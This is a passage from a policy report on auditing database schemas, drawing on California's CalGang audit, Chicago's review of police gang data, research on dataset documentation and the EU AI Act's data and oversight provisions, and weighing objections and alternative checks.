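| 13 of 100 people lacked adequate support for being listed | Accuracy |
| 42 people were less than a year old when police added them, 28 of them partly for "admitting" gang membership | Accuracy, though a limit on birth dates would have blocked the entries |
| Nobody had defined an offence "consistent with usual gang activity" | A category's meaning |
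| Gangs had no retention period, after which police must recheck or remove them | A missing rule and date |
| The software accepted dates in the future, so one record was due for deletion in the year 9997 | Permitted values |

The undefined offence shows how a vague category produces bad entries. Of 70 entries that used it, 29 lacked support. The auditors could find no arrest for nine of those, which is a plain data error. The other 20 were based on real arrests for common offences, such as drug possession or violating probation. Sonoma County's administrator defended an entry based on illegal ammunition by saying that possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime, which assumes the gang membership that the entry was supposed to help establish.

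A schema gap also limited the auditors. CalGang did not record creation dates for user accounts until 2009, so the auditors couldn't work out the age of half the accounts.

### Well-documented entries in bad categories

In 2017 California's legislature abolished three of the ten criteria: frequenting gang areas, statements in jail classification interviews, and identification by an untested informant. The auditors' figures show how those three had performed on accuracy:

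| Criteria | Entries checked | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The three later abolished | 99 | 9 (9%) |
| The seven that survived in some form | 464 | 122 (26%) |

The abolished criteria were better documented than the others, partly because the auditors accepted administrators' judgement about which areas were gang areas even when the officer had recorded nothing. But even an accurate record that a teenager was in a gang area reveals little if the teenager lives there. Academics and campaigners had raised this problem with the broad criteria, and auditors could not have found it by checking records for accuracy.

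According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Gang databases* (2026), the narrower replacement rule lets an officer count a person's presence at a specific gang-related address, but not solely because a listed person lives there. Officers must also weigh information that undermines a criterion. The original list had ten criteria for adding someone to the database and no place to record a denial. In one Sonoma case, police recorded an admission by a man who had told the jail he wasn't currently in the gang.

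### What changed in California

The California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendations* lists all nine recommendations to the legislature as enacted. The state's Department of Justice took over CalGang, and its October 2020 regulations set criteria for members and a retention period for gangs. But the two recommendations for a full review of existing gangs and members were only partly implemented, and Sonoma refused both recommendations addressed to it.

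CalGang also shrank, to 9,948 records by September 2025, but the audit can't be credited with much of the early decline. In 2014, before the auditors started, removals already exceeded additions by 17,330. At that rate the total would have fallen to about 69,000 by July 2020, when LAist (2020) reported almost 80,000. The decline would have slowed somewhat anyway, because fewer additions mean fewer deletions five years later. In July 2020 the state also blocked access to the Los Angeles police's entries, nearly a quarter of the total, after prosecutors charged three officers with falsifying gang records.

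Some of the later fall may reflect agencies moving their records elsewhere. The legislator who wrote a 2026 bill told the Senate committee that the number of agencies entering records had dropped from 214 to 19, and that many had moved to in-house databases, which the 2017 law doesn't cover. The bill would have extended the rules to those databases. Police chiefs objected that it would also cover case notes and unfinished investigations, and according to CalMatters a committee held it back in May 2026. If the legislator is right, the audit improved one schema but led some agencies to switch to others that nobody audits.

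The yearly audits that followed mostly check entries. The California Department of Justice gives four reasons why individual records failed in 2025: the agency didn't supply the source document, couldn't find it, had one that didn't support the entry, or had listed the person under a gang that no longer qualified. None of these reasons involves information that the record has no field for. Two agencies can also still enter the same person in different regions, an old design fault that means the annual count includes that person twice.

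### Chicago's review of police gang data

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019) found that police stored gang information in at least 18 forms, records and systems rather than in the single database that the public argued about, so an auditor would have had no single schema to examine. One of the largest sources was the Gang Arrest Card, which officers filled in when they arrested someone they believed to be in a gang. The office counted 134,242 people on these cards. Its reviewers also interviewed staff, attended training and public meetings, and analysed arrest data.

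StateScoop's *Chicago Police’s ‘gang database’ is disorganized and inaccurate, report finds* mentions errors such as mismatched record numbers and 90 birth dates before 1901. The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found problems with the database's design. There was no way to tell people that police had labelled them and no process for them to appeal. Old labels were not regularly deleted, and officers had no official way to correct a label they knew was wrong. Meanwhile, more than 500 outside agencies had access to the department's gang data.

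The Chicago Office of Inspector General made 30 recommendations, and the police promised a new system. Its follow-up, *OIG Finds That CPD Has Made Minimal Progress*, reported that the department had hardly begun to develop the system and had not clearly explained what it was for. In September 2023 the city's civilian police commission voted to scrap the project. The review gave opponents good evidence, and ending a system can be a reasonable result of an audit. But this case doesn't show that an audited schema leads to better decisions, because the improved schema never came into use.

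Neither case had a comparison group, and both audits came out amid lawsuits, campaigns and press coverage. The two cases show that outside auditors can find faults in categories and that legislators sometimes act on those findings, but nobody has shown that police made fewer mistakes about people afterwards.

### Does documentation get written and read?

A schema audit produces a document, so it matters how well similar documents have worked. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed datasheets, which answer standard questions about why someone collected a dataset, what it contains and what it shouldn't be used for.

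The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment in Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd asked 23 engineers to think aloud as they worked with a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet as well. Those 11 opened the datasheet, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The sample was small and the task artificial, and engineers who mention a problem may still use the data. Still, a test of schema audits would need a similar design.

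Outside experiments, people often leave dataset documentation unfinished. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about omissions would go, made up about 2% of the text.

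More recent figures on disclosure are no better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored major AI companies at an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the criteria had changed, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. In Britain, central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) counted only 33 records in the register by January 2025.

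Publishing a schema audit doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. California's Department of Justice must invite public comments on its annual CalGang report, but it received none on the previous year's report. A schema audit that is only posted on a website may well get no response either. If the audit leads to a changed form, or to a "not checked" value on the reviewer's screen, its effect doesn't depend on people reading it.

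### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law includes parts of a schema audit, but most of these requirements fall on developers and most do not yet apply. The closest is Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems trained on data to document their design choices and their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and say how to address them. A developer who used cost as a measure of illness would have to document that assumption, so an auditor could question it.

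Article 10 covers the data used for training, validation and testing. The city's agent reads the buildings register while it works, so Article 10 would usually not cover the register. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. The register could meet that standard by including a representative set of buildings and still record only one use for each.

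Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market, including how the developer obtained, selected and labelled the training data. Regulators can demand this file, but the public has no general right to see it. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They can hardly understand a limitation that nobody has identified, so this requirement depends on someone having done the work of an audit.

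Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically. For most high-risk systems it describes the purposes of the log and leaves the fields open. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, it sets a minimum:

| Minimum log field | What an auditor still can't tell from it |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Why someone used the system then |
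| Reference database searched | Which version of its categories was in force |
| Input data that led to a match | What the system failed to match |
| People who verified the result | What they looked at, and why they agreed |

The third field matters most for noticing omissions, because a log that meets only the minimum keeps the picture of someone the system matched, perhaps wrongly, but not of someone it missed. An auditor could study false matches but would learn almost nothing about missed ones. The fourth field exists because Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control where this is disproportionate under the law.

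None of these four articles binds developers yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act also leaves out most of the cases in this report. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European equivalent of Maven would be exempt. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing buildings to demolish. The list does include decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits, but Robodebt's averaging might not have counted as AI because it was conventional software that followed rules written by people.

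Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have incomplete personal data about them completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement". In effect, someone whose situation fits none of a field's permitted values can attach an explanation. Whether a reviewer or an AI agent sees that statement depends on the software.

### Objections to schema audits

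Auditors may share the designers' assumptions. California's auditors did to some extent, since they accepted officers' statements that a tattoo or style of dress was gang-related and checked only whether the officer had written it down. It would help to include people the categories describe and to compare the schema with incidents from elsewhere. Neither step removes the problem, because somebody still chooses which people to invite and which incidents to use.

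A second complaint is that every schema omits something, so an auditor can always report an omission, even one as trivial as the colour of a front door. The city therefore needs to ask what a new field would change. If N is the number of cases, p the share in which the missing fact is present, q the chance that recording it prevents a mistake, and L the value of preventing one, then the field is worth its cost C when

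N × p × q × L > C.

Suppose one of the 41 warehouses has a school in it, a weekend visit to each takes an hour, and visiting the one with the school has an 80% chance of preventing its mistaken demolition. The expected number of mistakes prevented is 41 × 1/41 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the visits take 41 hours. They are worthwhile if avoiding one such demolition is worth more than about 51 hours of work, which it obviously is. Checking the colour of the door, by contrast, would have almost no chance of preventing a mistake. In practice nobody knows either probability beforehand, and a trial on a few buildings would give only a rough estimate, but an auditor who has to write down a guess will find it harder to pad a report with trivial gaps.

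More fields can also mean more surveillance and more blanks, and this objection is hard to answer fully. CalGang had 200 data fields, according to the Senate committee's analysis, and police still entered infants. Three agencies told the auditors that they had used the database to screen job applicants or military recruits, which it was never meant for. But an audit can recommend removing a field, and the most important change to CalGang's categories was a deletion. Sometimes the gap can be closed without storing anything about individuals. For example, the city needs to know that people use building 17 on Saturdays, but it doesn't need the pupils' names.

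Secrecy stops some audits altogether, as Kamien complains of command platforms, and the Pentagon's new ontology working group may be unable to change that. But state auditors obtained all of CalGang's records, despite its proprietary software and confidential intelligence, because they had the legal authority. They then published the ten criteria without naming anyone in the database. Publishing a schema is usually less dangerous than publishing the data stored under it, but an adversary who knew the exact thresholds for a military warning could try to stay below them. It is better to have a cleared inspector who reports to a legislature review those thresholds than to publish them.

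The slowness of audits is a growing problem. California's auditors worked from data extracted in November 2015, and the regulations followed almost five years later. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes business systems in which a schema layer adapts continually in response to operational feedback. An annual audit of such a system would describe a version that no longer existed. Rerunning the auditor's questions as automatic tests after each change would show whether the schema had lost information those questions cover, but people would still have to check periodically for needs that nobody had included.

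Finally, an audit cannot by itself stop people from overriding warnings. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and they could have bypassed a better description of the data too. An auditor can find out whether the software lets someone proceed past a warning and who must sign, but making people obey takes rules and penalties. In California, the Department of Justice's main penalty is to cut off an agency's access to CalGang, which has little effect on a police force that keeps its own database.

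### Other ways to catch the same failures

Money spent on a schema audit isn't available for other checks, several of which catch failures that an audit would miss:

| Check | What it catches best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Schema audit | Facts that no field can hold, before they cause harm | False entries in good fields, and overrides |
| Outcome check | Any failure that shows up in results | Harm comes first, and the result must be measured outside the schema |
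| Independent second source | Errors and gaps that the two sources don't share | Somebody has to compare them |
| Channel for affected people | False entries, and facts that no designer thought of | People who don't know that a record or decision exists |

Outcome checks have the best evidence behind them. Researchers used one to find the bias in the health-risk algorithm, although they needed measures of health that the model wasn't trained to predict. For demolitions, an outcome check comes too late to help the people in the building. Outcome checks therefore suit frequent, reversible decisions such as benefit payments, and schema audits are more valuable where a single mistake can't be undone.

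The falsified records in Los Angeles are a good test of all four. An officer who invents an admission on a field interview card and then copies it into CalGang creates an entry that matches its source document. The state auditors' method would therefore pass the entry, and so would a schema audit, because the field for admissions worked as designed. According to the Los Angeles police, the case began when a mother in Van Nuys received a letter saying that her son was a gang member and went to a police station to object. A supervisor then checked the record against an independent source, body-camera video, and found that the record was wrong.

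Channels for contesting a listing also depend on their design. The state auditors found that earlier letters to juveniles and parents didn't say which criteria had led to the listing. Some parents replied with character references from school principals or church leaders, which couldn't help police find a specific mistake. Agencies that answered the auditors' survey reported that fewer than 3% of juveniles or their parents had contested a listing.

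The cheapest effective option for the city is probably to post a notice on each building two weeks before a demolition, with a telephone number and a question such as "Does anyone use this building?" The weekend school would see it on the first Saturday. The city wouldn't need a new theory of building use, and the notice could reach people who aren't on any list, though not a tenant who is away or can't read it. The city would still need a place to record the answers. If the person who takes the call has only the "use" field to fill in, the school's reply will end up in the same place as the surveyor's note.
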